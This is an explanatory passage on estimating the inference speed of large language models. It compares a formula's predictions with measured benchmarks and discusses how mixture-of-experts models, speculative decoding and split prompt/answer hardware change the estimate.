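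Finn compared these predictions with InferenceMAX, a set of measurements of real systems. Most setups achieved 20% to 50% of the predicted performance. Chen's formula came closer to the measured result in its test on one chip, but Finn's comparison involved many users and the software that schedules their requests. The shortfall grew when more chips shared a model, probably because the calculation ignores the time they spend communicating. Part of the gap in response times comes from comparing a theoretical minimum with a measured average.

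Newer designs change what an engineer puts into the formula. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so Finn advises counting the active parameters instead of the total. Speculative decoding lets the chips process more tokens in each generation step, which makes better use of each memory read. Some companies also process prompts on one set of chips and generate answers on another, so they can choose chips with fast arithmetic for prompts and chips with fast memory for answers.
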